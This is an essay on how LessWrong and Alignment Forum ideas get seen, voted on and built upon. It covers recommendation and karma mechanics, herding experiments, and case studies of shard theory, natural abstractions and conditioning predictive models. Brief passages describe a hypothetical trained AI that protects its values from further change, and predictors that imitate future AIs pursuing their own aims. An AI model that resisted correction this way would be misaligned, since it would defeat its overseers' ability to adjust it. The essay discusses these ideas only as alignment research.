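Ruby added the age rule after seeing that, without one, the software recommended the most "clickbait-y" posts, and mostly recent ones. In early tests, those recommendations led users in a randomly chosen group to click 20 to 30% more often than a control group. Forcing the software to include older posts reduced clicks, but Ruby thought that doing so was obviously the right choice. Ruby rated the resulting recommendations seven out of ten for quality and six for personalisation.

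The recommendation engine, which an outside company supplies, uses three signals: whether a user clicked on a post, whether they scrolled as far as the comments, and whether they voted. It doesn't use links from other posts, so if five alignment researchers build on a neglected post from 2019 and link to it, their links don't directly make the engine more likely to recommend it to a sixth. Votes don't help old posts much either, since people vote on them far less. One reader went back to the old list because they wanted to see old posts that people were saying interesting things about, not just clicking on. A team member replied that active discussion didn't seem to be much of a factor in the recommendations.

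Another reader pointed out that recommending a 17-year-old essay doesn't show people its later corrections. Comments on the oldest posts appear oldest first, because the early site had no threads and the conversations would make no sense in another order. A recent comment reporting that a result failed to replicate can therefore be far down the page. Readers suggested moving recent comments into a separate block at the top, and Ruby was open to a change like that.

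Even good personal recommendations have a drawback for a research community, because they show members different posts. When everyone sees the same new posts, an author can assume that colleagues have at least read the titles, and replies gather in one place. Ruby gave this as a reason for leaving half the list unchanged.

In May 2025 the team also started testing a continuous feed of posts, quick takes and comments, which it described in *LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]*. Users could put the feed on the home page in place of the "Recent Discussion" section, a chronological list of posts with new comments. In that section, a new comment could also bring any old post back to the home page for a while. The feed lets users set how much of each kind of content they see, but some testers missed the old list. One liked recent comments partly because a reply to a new comment was more likely to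 get an answer.

### Why newer posts have higher scores

Readers looking for older posts can sort by karma instead, but scores from different years aren't comparable. The best evidence is from the EA Forum, which ran on LessWrong's code in 2022. At one point that year, 32 of its 50 highest-scoring posts were less than a year old, and the top three were less than a month old.

The rise in karma came partly from more readers and partly from a change in the voting system in late 2018. Before then, each vote on the EA Forum was worth one point. The new system gave some users two points for a normal vote, introduced strong votes, and made users' votes stronger as they gained karma. A 2022 post by the philosopher William MacAskill had over 500 karma from 250 voters. The software apparently never re-weighted old votes, so many comments on older posts still have exactly as much karma as votes. The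 older posts themselves probably got most of their karma later, from readers who upvoted them under the new system.

To keep posts about the community from dominating the front page, the forum's team used to rank them as if they had 25 fewer karma points. As karma inflation raised scores, this penalty had less effect, so in June 2022 the team replaced it with a percentage reduction. The reduction was 25% for existing users who had never changed the setting and 50% for new users and anyone not logged in.

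A simple correction is to divide each post's karma by the average for posts from the same month. When one user did this for the EA Forum's posts up to March 2021, a post from 2014 came first and posts from 2015 took places 11 to 13, but most of the top 15 were still from 2020 and 2021. The method is also flawed because a post's karma includes votes cast long after its first month. One 2015 post on the list had about 10 karma for most of its life, its author recalled, and then gradually rose to 59, probably because newer posts kept linking to it. If that's right, links were bringing in karma, the reverse of what the home page would suggest.

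The EA Forum later added its own option to sort posts by inflation-adjusted karma. A user compared this ranking with the results of the forum's Decade Review, in which people had scored old posts in hindsight, and found a correlation of 0.47. The figure is rough because more than half of the reviewed posts in the comparison were missing from the top 371 by adjusted karma, and the user assigned all of those a rank of 1,000. Still, it suggests that karma is only a fair guide to what readers will value years later.

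Karma inflation also affects total pingback karma. When scores are rising, a link from a recent post adds more to the total than a link from an equally good old post. An early post that researchers stopped citing before scores rose will look less important than it was.

### How early votes attract more votes

A post's karma may also grow because it is already high. The karma a post gains in an hour is the number of people who read it multiplied by their average vote, and both can depend on its current score. A high score keeps the post near the top, where more people see it, and some will open it just to keep up with what everyone else is reading. Readers may also take the score as a sign of quality and vote more generously.

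The result is an information cascade, in which people rely on each other's judgements instead of forming their own. Each person may be acting sensibly, because a stranger's upvote carries some information. But if later voters mostly follow the first ten, a hundred votes provide much less evidence than a hundred independent judgements would.

A simple model shows how much luck could affect votes. Suppose two posts are equally good and have one vote each. Every new voter picks one of them, with a probability equal to that post's share of the votes so far. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn. In the long run, a post's share of the votes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so in one case out of five, one of the two posts ends up with at least 90%. If the first post starts with three votes and the other with one, the first finishes ahead seven times out of eight.

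Real voters are not this suggestible, and they can upvote both posts or neither. The ranking formula also cuts the process short by moving both posts down the page within a few days. This limits the lead a lucky post can gain, but it leaves an unlucky one very little time to catch up.

One EA Forum user proposed hiding every new post's karma and author for the first 24 hours, so that early readers would spread their attention more evenly across posts. A cascade could still start on the second day, but it would start from scores that better reflected the posts' quality. The drawback is that, for a post's first day, readers would lack the karma and author's name they use to decide what to read. The user wanted the idea tested before recommending it, and guessed that cascades weren't that big a problem in effective altruism.

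Differences in audience can produce a similar pattern without any copying. On the EA Forum, all ten of the highest-karma posts of 2022 were about the effective altruism community itself, although such posts received less than a third of the year's karma. Nearly everyone there has an opinion about the community, but only a few can judge a post on forecasting methods or animal welfare. Posts about the community therefore drew more voters and more karma, which kept them on the front page longer, where more people voted on them. The forum's team worried that authors would draw the wrong conclusion and write more about subjects everyone has an opinion on.

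Far more people might vote on a general argument about whether AI will kill everyone than on a theorem about reasoning agents. The Alignment Forum's omega score should reduce this gap a little, but the people whose votes it counts are also split among several schools of research.

A member of the LessWrong team thought that a post's title and opening paragraphs largely determine its first burst of attention. In this person's experience, good posts with weak openings still found readers, but it took much longer because people had to hear about them from each other. This delay hurts a post's visibility because its score falls by the hour.

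### What experiments elsewhere have found

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested fairly directly whether scores influence voters, on a social news site where users rated each other's comments. Over five months, the researchers randomly gave 4,049 of 101,281 new comments an upvote and 1,942 a downvote, and left the rest alone. The first person to see one of the upvoted comments was 32% more likely to upvote it than if it had been left alone. By the end of the study, the upvoted comments had ratings 25% higher on average.

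The downvotes didn't have the same lasting effect. They made further downvotes more likely, but they also prompted other readers to upvote the comment, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The herding appeared under stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not under those about economics or IT.

That site did not sort its comments by rating, so the extra upvotes came from seeing the number and not from a better position. On LessWrong, both would add upvotes. An EA Forum user once suggested repeating the experiment there, with a bot that would vote at random on new posts. No one yet knows how strong the effect is among people who value independent thinking.

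*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) also examined the effect of position. The researchers built a website where 14,341 people, many of them teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight separate "worlds", where participants also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, so any differences between their final charts had to come from chance and from people following one another.

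The charts differed a lot. When people could see the download counts, popular songs became more popular, unpopular songs became less so, and it was harder to predict which songs would succeed. Success was even more unequal and unpredictable in a second version of the experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. Quality still had some effect. The songs that people liked best when choosing alone rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

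If LessWrong works like this, the front page is unlikely to bury a brilliant post or make a terrible one popular. But for the many decent posts in between, a few early votes could decide whether 50 people read a post or 500. The comparison is imperfect, because a researcher choosing a problem to work on has more at stake than a teenager choosing a free song, and the songs had no age penalty.

Neither experiment measured whether people later built on what they found. In *Positional effects on citation and readership in arXiv*, Haque and Ginsparg (2009) came closer by measuring citations. At the time, arXiv announced each day's new papers in order of arrival. The daily deadline was 4 p.m. US Eastern time, so a paper that arrived just after it went to the top of the next list. Astrophysics papers in first place later had a median citation count 83% higher than those further down.

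However, many authors knew how the list worked and raced to submit a few seconds after the deadline. They may well have saved this effort for their best papers. Haque and Ginsparg therefore looked separately at papers that arrived later, on days when nobody had rushed, and so seemed to have reached the top by accident. These papers still had an advantage, but it was 44% instead of 83%. The advantage fell from 50% to 38% in one branch of high-energy physics and from 100% to 71% in another.

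So visibility seems to have raised citations in all three fields, and selection by the authors seems to explain much of the rest. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, and some of the "accidental" papers may have come from authors who were aiming for the top but submitted a little late. It also covers physicists two decades ago, who were reading a list without votes. But it's the nearest thing to evidence that where research appears on a page can change how often later researchers cite it.

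### From being seen to being built on

Nobody seems to have tested whether getting more readers on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum leads more researchers to build on a post. A post that stays near the top of the page for three days will have more readers than one that disappears overnight, but more researchers won't necessarily extend its argument or rerun its experiment.

Karma and pingbacks could rise together even if the home page listed posts in random order. Better posts may get more votes because readers recognize their quality, and more links because later authors find them useful. An author's reputation could also raise both numbers, since people vote for and cite names they know.

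The gap between karma and pingbacks among the top posts of 2022 also suggests that visibility alone does not get a post cited. Christiano's reply to *AGI Ruin* presumably had about as many readers as the original, but it drew far fewer links. Many authors also found *How likely is deceptive alignment?* even though it was not especially prominent on the front page. Researchers can find posts through colleagues, search engines and reading lists, so they may need the front page less than casual readers do.

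A researcher could use delays in frontpage approval to run a test much like the arXiv study. Some posts wait for hours only because they went up while the moderators were asleep. The researcher could compare these with posts on similar subjects that a moderator approved immediately, and see which group had more follow-ups by other authors two years later. Authors who publish at three in the morning may differ from those who wait until nine, so it would help to compare posts by the same author.

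The LessWrong team may already have data for a better test. In May 2024 it switched a random group of users to Enriched, a list that included more old posts, and left others on the list of new ones. If visibility affects what people link to, the Enriched group should have later linked to older posts more often than the other group. The difference could be hard to detect, since most users rarely write posts and the team made Enriched the default soon afterwards. But random assignment would rule out the rival explanation, because both groups could link to the same good and bad posts.

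## How later posts answer, extend or drop an idea

Alex Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) is a story about how someone might train an AI to make diamonds. GreaterWrong's copy lists 57 incoming links, 28 from posts and 29 from comments. One of the linking posts is a list of objections, another reduces the theory behind the story to nine claims, and a third is about using two Kindles at once.

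The links that matter more to alignment research tend to come from five kinds of follow-up, all of which Turner's theory has had. An author may continue their own idea in a new post. Other people may adopt its vocabulary, with or without its content. They may object to the idea, test it, or write a synthesis, which gathers claims from scattered posts and tries to state them exactly. A passing mention, such as one in a post about e-readers, adds little to the research.

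### Shard theory

On 4 September 2022, Turner and Quintin Pope published *The shard theory of human values*, which is about how people come to value things. CHAI, the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, gives an example in its notice *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). When you see a friend smile, your brain's reward system activates and strengthens whatever thoughts led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. After enough of these events, you have a "friendship shard", an influence on your decisions that switches on in the right context. LessWrong's wiki page *Shard Theory* adds that the shards in a large neural network might be clever enough to negotiate with one another.

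The diamond post followed in October. It continued the theory by applying it to a machine, and it was much more specific. Turner chose diamonds because they avoid the complexity of human values while still testing whether a trainer can give an AI a particular goal. (In the story, it's fine if the AI kills everyone, so long as it then makes lots of diamonds.)

The training starts with a network that already has a concept of diamonds from its earlier data. The trainers reward it for approaching a diamond and penalise it for approaching a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object that isn't a diamond. The simplest rule that fits these rewards is to approach if there's a diamond, so Turner expects the network to learn that rule first. The trainers then set harder tasks, such as chess and mazes, always with a diamond at the end. By the time the AI is smart enough to understand its own training,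 it cares about diamonds and protects that value from further change. Turner listed five open questions, beginning with whether shard theory is broadly right.

Nate Soares of MIRI objected about a week later, on 13 October, in *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem*. He argued that an AI trained only around diamonds would never learn to think, and that tasks requiring thought would reward many other goals. He also expected the AI to pick up related goals, such as seeking glittering things or being near diamonds. He thought nobody could tell which of these goals would survive once the AI began to reflect on itself and resolve its inner conflicts.

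Turner answered nearly point by point in the comments. He wrote that the chess and mazes were already in the story, and that Soares had looked for the argument about reflection in the wrong part of the post. Turner also hadn't claimed to solve the problem of building an AI that makes as many diamonds as possible. He thought such an AI would be extremely hard to build and a bad goal for research. But he accepted that unpredictable changes during reflection were still "a live and legit worry". The exchange clarified what Turner was claiming but left the main disagreement mostly unresolved.

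On 16 December, Turner added a note near the top of the diamond post saying that the story was not about a maximizer. This corrected how people read the post but didn't change its claim, since the second paragraph already said that the AI only had to make a lot of diamonds, not maximize them.

Three days later, Lawrence Chan published a synthesis, *Shard Theory in Nine Theses*, which separated claims that earlier posts had treated as one. For example, someone could easily accept that an agent's values depend heavily on the order of its experiences but reject the claim that a trainer can control the result. Chan also noted that there was no very precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. Jacy Reese Anthis had already divided the research programme into four parts, and *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, published in January 2023, was the third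 attempt in a few months to say what the theory was.

Turner's team then tested part of it. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, from March 2023, examines a small network that other researchers had trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the corner. Before starting, each team member wrote down what they expected to find.

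Shard theory predicted that the mouse's behaviour would depend on its straight-line distance from the cheese as well as how far it had to walk. An agent that simply maximised its reward should care only about the walking distance. The team fitted a statistical model to 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 more. The model correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese 83.3% of the time, compared with 69.1% for always guessing that it would. Straight-line distance did seem to matter, as did the distance from the cheese to the corner, which was the strongest factor. A fourth factor had the opposite effect from the one the team expected, and they wrote that they were confused about it.

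The team later published a more careful statistical analysis that dealt with the overlap between the factors. The odd fourth factor turned out to be an artefact. The evidence for walking distance and for the cheese's distance from the corner held up well, but the evidence for straight-line distance, the effect the team had predicted, was weak. The mouse's preference for cheese near the corner still fits the idea of a goal that depends on context. It would also fit other theories in which a network learns a collection of habits, so it only modestly supports shard theory in particular.

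The team got more use out of a technique than out of the theory. They recorded the network's internal activations with and without cheese in the same maze, took the difference, and subtracted it while the network ran. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese. Turner estimated the chance that the same technique could change what a language model values at 60% early in the project, 35% on 4 March and 65% on 9 March. By May the team had published a post about steering GPT-2-XL, a language model, by adding a vector to its activations, a method that doesn't require accepting shard theory.

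The theory developed more slowly. In early 2024 Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, complained in a quick take that shard theory was "not a theory, or even a hypothesis". He saw it as a new way of saying what many machine-learning researchers already assumed, that networks are sets of heuristics. He thought the interesting question was how rational agents emerge from such sets. Turner agreed that the theory had a substantial gap there. He wrote that he had burned out before getting past introductory material, had grown sick of posting on the site and had decided to get experimental results instead.

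*Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compared the theory with existing research on human learning, without a new experiment. The theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning fairly well, but it leaves out top-down influences that could make values less tied to particular situations. Later, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* asked whether models that reason in text had settled anything about the theory. One commenter replied that it describes current models well but is "dangerously incomplete" for smarter ones, which might come to pursue reward after all. The question opens with Chan's nine theses rather than Pope and Turner's own post, so at least for the person asking, Chan's synthesis had become the standard statement of the theory.

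The word "shard" has spread further. *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* suggests a way to break down the changes that reinforcement learning makes to a language model, and offers "shards" as a possible name for the pieces. *Shard narcissism as delusion of unembededness*, from June 2026, uses the word to discuss people who want a relationship or a new language but never make time for it. Neither use is evidence for or against the original theory.

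### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth had been working on natural abstractions since about 2020. His hypothesis is that the world has good short summaries and that many different minds will learn to use the same ones. A mouse fleeing a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not where each of the cat's hairs is. The same is true of almost any other creature that has to deal with the cat. If AI systems share our concepts, it should be easier to tell them what we want or to find out what they are thinking about.

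Wentworth developed the natural abstraction hypothesis over many posts, each adding a small piece. He split it into three claims: that good summaries exist, that humans use them, and that other minds converge on them. But he stated most of his definitions and proofs informally, so readers could easily mistake a conjecture for a theorem.

In March 2023, Lawrence Chan (who also wrote the nine theses), Lang and Jenner tried to sort this out in *Natural Abstractions*. They showed Wentworth a draft and checked their understanding with him in person. Their main distinction is between two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that many minds learn similar abstractions. The second is that a particular piece of mathematics, based on information that appears redundantly in many places, describes those abstractions.

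They then divided the first claim further. One mind might track both the angular velocity ω and the temperature T of a rotating gear, while another might track only the mixture aω + bT, for some numbers a and b. Changing a and b slightly would give endless minds with slightly different concepts. All of these minds could still ignore the jiggling of individual atoms, so ruling them out takes a separate claim that the abstractions minds actually use form a roughly discrete set. Charlie Steiner had earlier worried that there might be too many similar abstractions for the idea to help with alignment, and the new breakdown showed which claims his worry affected.

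Chan, Lang and Jenner also formally proved several of Wentworth's results, including the Telephone theorem. Roughly, according to this theorem, when information passes through a very long series of systems, each bit ends up either perfectly preserved or lost. The proofs made Wentworth's claims more exact and confirmed that they held under stated conditions.

They then criticised the research because its theorems concerned infinite limits, while real minds are finite. They also said that its definitions seemed to depend on which variables you use to describe the world, and that there had been no major experiments in more than three years of work on what Wentworth considered a mostly empirical claim.

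Wentworth replied in the comments. He agreed about the infinite limits and said he had been working on the problem for a couple of months. He also withdrew his claim that a certain kind of constraint implied a simple, low-dimensional summary, saying he had been "a bit overexcited at the time". He still defended his position on the choice of variables, arguing that physics is local, so it makes no sense to use variables that mix up distant patches of space. One of the critics answered that physicists reasonably describe a group of particles by its centre of mass, which does mix them.

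They also disagreed about how precise to be. Wentworth thought academics put too much effort into making work defensible, and that formalising an idea too early can lock in the wrong version. He had run some simple checks on small image-recognition networks, but only to answer his own questions. The critic admitted to adding things to papers purely to make them defensible, but still thought more precision would get Wentworth to true results faster.

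Wentworth's later work looks more precise. With David Lorell, he developed the theory of natural latents. A latent is a variable that you infer rather than observe. Roughly, it is natural if, once you know it, learning about one part of the system gives you almost no further information about the others, and if you can still work it out when any one part is missing. The average speed of the molecules in a gas is a rough example, because you can estimate it about as well from most of the molecules as from all of them. Wentworth and Lorell prove that, under these conditions, two agents who agree in their predictions can translate between their concepts, and that small violations of the conditions weaken the result only to a limited extent. This partly answers the complaint about infinite limits, but it doesn't show that real minds learn such variables, so the call for experiments still stands.

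*Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, lists the natural latents paper alongside other theories of concepts, including Sam Eisenstat's "condensation" and a paper on factored space models. Lang, one of the three critics, co-wrote the factored space paper. The survey estimates that one to ten people work on the whole area.

People have kept raising objections, sometimes without knowing about earlier ones. *Abstractions are not Natural* was nearly finished when someone told its author that an existing post, *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, covered much of the same ground. The author published anyway, because the new post approached the question slightly differently, and linked to the earlier post at the top. In the discussion afterwards, the author was still trying to establish what the hypothesis meant, and asked what would count as strong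 evidence against it. The author quoted Chan, Lang and Jenner's synthesis, which had carefully answered the first question, but people were still using the same name for different claims.

A co-author later reviewed the synthesis and was proud of the breakdown, but less sure that it had been "particularly useful or impactful".

### *Simulators* and conditioning

*Simulators*, published in September 2022 under the name janus, proposed distinguishing a language model from the characters it produces. A model trained to predict text can produce a doctor, a liar or a fictional robot, depending on the prompt. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters simulacra, and argued that a character's goals are not the model's goals. The word "simulator" caught on, and many posts that use it draw on little more from *Simulators* than this distinction.

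The posts on conditioning generative models came before *Simulators*, though they may seem to have grown out of it. Adam Jermyn published the first, *Conditioning Generative Models*, in June 2022, and he and others added more over the summer. They asked whether you could safely get useful work out of a model by choosing what it has to predict.

Suppose you prompt a very capable model with the title page of an alignment paper from 2040. To continue the text, it has to predict what such a paper would say, which might teach you something, but also who wrote it. If it predicts that AIs with their own aims will be writing most papers by 2040, its best continuation is whatever one of those AIs would write. Improving the predictor doesn't help, because the danger comes from predicting accurately.

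In February 2023, Evan Hubinger, Jermyn and three co-authors brought this work together and extended it in a long paper, *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which they also published as a sequence on the forum. The paper stated the assumption that language models are predictors, described the problem of models predicting other AIs, and compared ways to steer them towards predicting human authors instead. Its claims were more precise than those in the earlier work, but it supported them mostly with argument, and experiments were still needed to test whether real models work this way.

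*Simulators* had far more pingbacks in Raemon's count than any of the conditioning posts, but the conditioning posts fed most directly into a sustained piece of research. Researchers can pass on a good term in half a sentence, while the conditioning posts mainly helped people working on the problem they addressed.

### An essay that few people took up

In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, Paul Christiano asked when an AI that doesn't share our values would still be a good successor to humanity, one we should be happy to hand the future over to. He distinguished this from whether an AI deserves moral concern, a question easily confused with it. A being might suffer and so deserve our care, yet do nothing worthwhile with the universe. Christiano thought the question about successors was neglected and urgent, and perhaps the most important in moral philosophy at the time.

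Forum users have since remarked on how little discussion followed Christiano's arguments. The general subject has received more attention since then. Joe Carlsmith's essays on "otherness and control", from early 2024, deal at length with how humans should regard AIs whose values differ from ours, and in 2025 Jan Kulveit wrote about "successionism", the view that AI ought to replace us. Christiano's own arguments have probably still had little discussion, and nobody seems to have developed them or attacked them as Soares attacked the diamond story.

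One reason may be that the essay gives other researchers little to do next. Turner ended with questions that people could investigate in small networks, and Wentworth's theorems had gaps for someone to fill. It's hard to know what experiment would show that an AI was a worthy heir. The question was also less urgent in 2018, when no AI could hold a decent conversation.

### Corrections in the comments

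On the forums, writers can answer their critics the same day and in the same place, and people whom no editor would have thought to ask often join in. Journals can take months to print an exchange, and replies to criticism of a paper rarely appear where the criticism did. A physicist joined the forum discussion of natural abstractions after a colleague noticed a resemblance to the physicist's work on quantum mechanics. He explained that his field had also struggled with definitions that depend on the choice of variables, and that several researchers there had settled on spatial locality as the solution, much as Wentworth had.

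Comments can also raise serious technical objections. One reader of the diamond story pointed out that it relies on early training having a lasting influence, so that the simple diamond rule learned first still controls behavior later. The reader argued that each update changes a very large network only slightly, so this influence might fade as networks grow. The reader wasn't sure, since larger networks usually also train on more data. If the argument is right, an experiment on a small maze-solver might provide little evidence about the systems that matter.

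The best outcome when someone objects to a post is that the author corrects it. Chan's nine theses include a comparison with a theory by Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher. Byrnes objected in the comments, and Chan added a note at the comparison, saying the sentence was imprecise and linking to the reply, so everyone who reads the passage now sees the correction.

Wentworth withdrew his claim about constraints in a comment on someone else's post, so the withdrawal is much harder to find. Unless he also edited the original post, its readers would have to notice the synthesis among the pingbacks, open it, and scroll past a very long text and its footnotes to the comments. Turner's explanation of why he stopped developing shard theory is in a comment on Ngo's quick take. A newcomer who reads only the main shard theory posts could easily conclude that the project is still under way,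 or that somebody refuted it.

Some of the argument takes place off the site. During a long exchange about whether errors in the reward signal would ruin the diamond plan, Turner told his critic that he would come by for lunch, where they could probably have a better discussion, and they may well have resolved the question in person.

### How far these cases generalise

These ideas are on record because people cared about them. *The shard theory of human values*, *Simulators* and several of Wentworth's posts were among the hundred posts on Raemon's list for 2022. These examples can show that forum posts sometimes lead to formal proofs, experiments and retractions, and roughly how that happens, but not how often, because nobody chooses a post that was ignored as the start of a chain.

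Few people write these syntheses. Chan wrote or co-wrote the best-known ones for both shard theory and natural abstractions. Without his work, both ideas might have stayed scattered across dozens of posts for much longer. Most posts presumably have no one to synthesize them.

The full list of posts that link to the diamond post is a better guide than the chain picked from it, though it still covers only one unusually successful post. Excluding a duplicate on the EA Forum, 27 posts link to it. All but six appeared before June 2023, within eight months of the original. One of the 27, Turner's own *Reward is not the optimization target*, is from July 2022, before the diamond post, so he must have added the link later.

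At least five of the 27 are by Turner. Another five, all by other people, have "shard theory" in the title and are fairly clearly about it. The other 17 include the one about Kindles, Raemon's own pingback ranking and a list of uses for a "proof oracle" that readers voted down to −14. Some of the rest may well build substantively on the diamond story, but you would have to read them to tell.

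## The dispute over missing related-work sections

Academic write-ups of experiments normally include a related-work section, which describes the closest earlier research and explains how the new work differs. Most posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum don't have one. A post may link to an earlier one in passing without explaining why, as most of the 27 posts that link to Turner's diamond story do. Since at least 2022, researchers with ties to academia have been arguing about whether forum authors should do more to explain how their work relates to earlier research.

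### Why an expert might stop reading

One of the clearest complaints about missing related-work sections came up in a discussion of the growing number of AI posts on LessWrong. In *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*, posted on 6 October 2022, Raemon asked how users felt about the increase. No main subject had made up more than 30% of LessWrong's posts in 2021, but in April 2022 the number of AI posts jumped while most other subjects stayed level. One of Raemon's worries was that people with other things to contribute would leave.

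Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley who posts as jsteinhardt, replied that he was visiting less often too, even though he works on AI. There was too much to read, so he read almost none of it. When he skimmed a post, it usually looked like something he had thought about before. A paper would cite the earlier work and say how it was related, but most posts did neither. The author might be adding to the earlier work, trying to explain it better, or reinventing it without having heard of it. Steinhardt couldn't easily tell which, so he normally gave up on the post.

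A hypothetical example shows why this is sensible. Suppose one familiar-looking post in five contains a new idea, and it takes 15 minutes of reading to find out whether a post does. The reader then spends 75 minutes for each new idea. If every post had an honest sentence about what it adds, and finding that sentence took a minute, the reader would spend five minutes checking the posts and 15 reading the new one, for a total of 20 minutes.

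Only readers who know the earlier work can give up on a post because it looks familiar. These are the readers an author most needs, because they could have told the author about that work.

Steinhardt proposed a stronger norm that posts about AI should cite what they build on, explain how they relate to it and say what is new. He expected this to lead to fewer but better posts and make it easier to choose what to read, and called it a "win-win-win". Two or three sentences near the top of a post would often be enough to meet this norm, and he didn't ask anyone to survey a field.

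No one who replied to Steinhardt disputed his description of the posts. Viliam, another user, said that visiting less often wasn't necessarily bad, since the site doesn't sell ads, but agreed that filling the front page with things people don't care about was a bad way to achieve that. Someone else wanted the comment editor to search for related papers and posts as people typed, because formatting citations for LessWrong was tedious. A third user suggested that GPT-3 could look for earlier posts on the same subject, but hadn't got around to building anything.

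Ruby, from the LessWrong team, had thought for years about a standard format for alignment articles, similar to the one journals use, and said it could possibly require such comparisons. The difficulty was convincing writers that the format improved their posts and was worth the effort. Ruby wanted to experiment with it.

A post from 14 December 2022 links to Steinhardt's comment complaining about missing citations, so Steinhardt wrote the comment within ten weeks of Raemon's question, unless the post's author added the link later. Three more posts, including the 2023 synthesis of natural abstractions, and one other comment have since linked to his complaint.

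### Fourteen papers and a break in the page

The argument became more heated in May 2023, in the comments on *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector*, the post that came out of Turner's work on the maze-solving mouse. The team gave a language model two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set of internal activations from the other. When they added the difference back while the model was writing something else, its output changed. The post described this as "a new way of interacting with LLMs".

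Dan Hendrycks, who founded the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and posts as Dan H, asked whether "these sorts of posts" could have more thorough related-work sections. He said that such sections in empirical papers usually mention at least ten works. In an update to his comment, he said that after looking for *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* for many minutes, he had found a single sentence about it, in a footnote.

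Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team, didn't understand the complaint. He counted about ten works in the section and its footnotes, enough to meet what he called Hendrycks's "pretty arbitrarily established bar", and more throughout the post. He also said he didn't know the field well enough to say whether anything important was missing.

Daniel Filan, another reader, then worked out that Hendrycks had apparently mistaken a break in the page partway through the related-work section for its end. The section continued below the break with five more works in the main text, from 2013 to 2016, and others in footnotes. Hendrycks agreed that he had misread the page and had thought the section mentioned only two works.

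He stood by the rest of his criticism. He said that the works below the break were much older, and that the recent paper he thought most similar was still discussed in only that one sentence. He didn't know whether the two methods differed much, and he wanted the authors to tell him.

Turner explained that the references had been in the body of an earlier draft. He had moved some of them into footnotes so that readers would reach the results sooner. He then gathered them in an appendix and added a paragraph about the task-arithmetic paper.

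The two methods are similar. A model's weights are the numbers it keeps after training, while its activations are the temporary numbers it computes as it processes text. In task arithmetic, researchers train a model further on a task, subtract the old weights from the new ones, and add or subtract that difference to change the model's behavior. Turner's team changed the activations instead, without further training. One reader thought this was a large practical advantage, since running the model on a couple of prompts takes far less data and computing power than training it.

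Hendrycks accepted that the new method was more efficient but asked whether it worked as well. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, agreed that a peer reviewer could very sensibly ask for a direct comparison, for example on reducing toxic text. The request for citations had led to a request for an experiment, which would have been more useful to readers than ten more references.

Habryka pointed out that the related-work section of a recent paper Hendrycks had co-written was mostly a list, with perhaps half a sentence on each item. Hendrycks answered that the right amount of comparison depends on how close the earlier work is. In another of his papers, he had spent two paragraphs contrasting his method with the two most similar methods, and about half the paper testing against them. He also conceded that his first comment would have been better if it had asked for a fuller comparison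 with specific papers. This was a good concession, because his original request for "10+ works" had led people to focus on the number of references.

### A new method, or an old one in a new place?

Then Steinhardt joined in. He couldn't tell either whether the post was basically the same as the task-arithmetic paper. He assumed that it was, and the paragraph Turner had added hadn't helped. He was also annoyed about how the discussion was going. Hendrycks was the only person raising an important point, he wrote, and a moderator was nitpicking at him for it. Other people with the expertise had given up on the site or decided it wasn't worth their time, largely because of responses like that one. (He had been one of Hendrycks's doctoral advisers, so this was not quite a second opinion from a stranger.)

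Turner replied that the two works were very different. He offered a clearer version of his paragraph, with two extra sentences saying that his team added a vector to the activations rather than modifying the weights. He defended the section as a whole, which cited 14 papers and which he had written with Steinhardt's 2022 complaint in mind. He didn't think Habryka had been nitpicking, since the correction had helped Hendrycks understand the post.

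Steinhardt spent about an hour on a longer and friendlier answer. He first said that the post was far more thorough than nearly everything else on LessWrong, and that he had commented because it was one of the few machine-learning posts there that might teach him something. But he saw the method as one of a family of methods for controlling image or text models, in which a researcher finds a direction by training or averaging and then applies it to the weights or activations. There was already a lot of research on activations in image models, and some on changing them in language models. In his view, Turner's team had "adapted some well-explored ideas" to a use they cared about, and calling the result new could mislead readers.

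Part of his case was that averaging is "more or less the same as one step of gradient descent", the standard way to train a network. In the simplest setting this is exactly right. Take n pieces of text that have some quality and n that don't, and write ā and b̄ for the average activations in the two groups. Averaging gives the direction ā − b̄. The alternative is to train a classifier, a vector w that should give positive scores to the first group and negative scores to the second. With the usual logistic loss, summed over all the examples, and a start at w = 0, one training step gives

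w = (ηn/2) × (ā − b̄),

where η is the size of the step. The two vectors point the same way and differ only in length.

Further steps would usually change the direction of w, though, and the calculation covers training a small classifier, while task arithmetic retrains the whole model. The similarity is therefore weaker for the paper that started the argument. To extend the argument from activations to weights, Steinhardt relied on a rule of thumb that what works on one usually works on the other.

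His position and Turner's were compatible. The word "new" could be fair to readers who want to use the method, since they care a lot that it needs two prompts and no training, but misleading to readers who know the research on image models and see a familiar trick. A good comparison with that research would have given both groups what they needed.

Steinhardt also didn't claim to know all the earlier work. He said he would be surprised if nobody working on controlled text generation had tried changing activations, but he wasn't sure. It seems harsh to expect a newcomer to know whether this had been tried when Steinhardt didn't.

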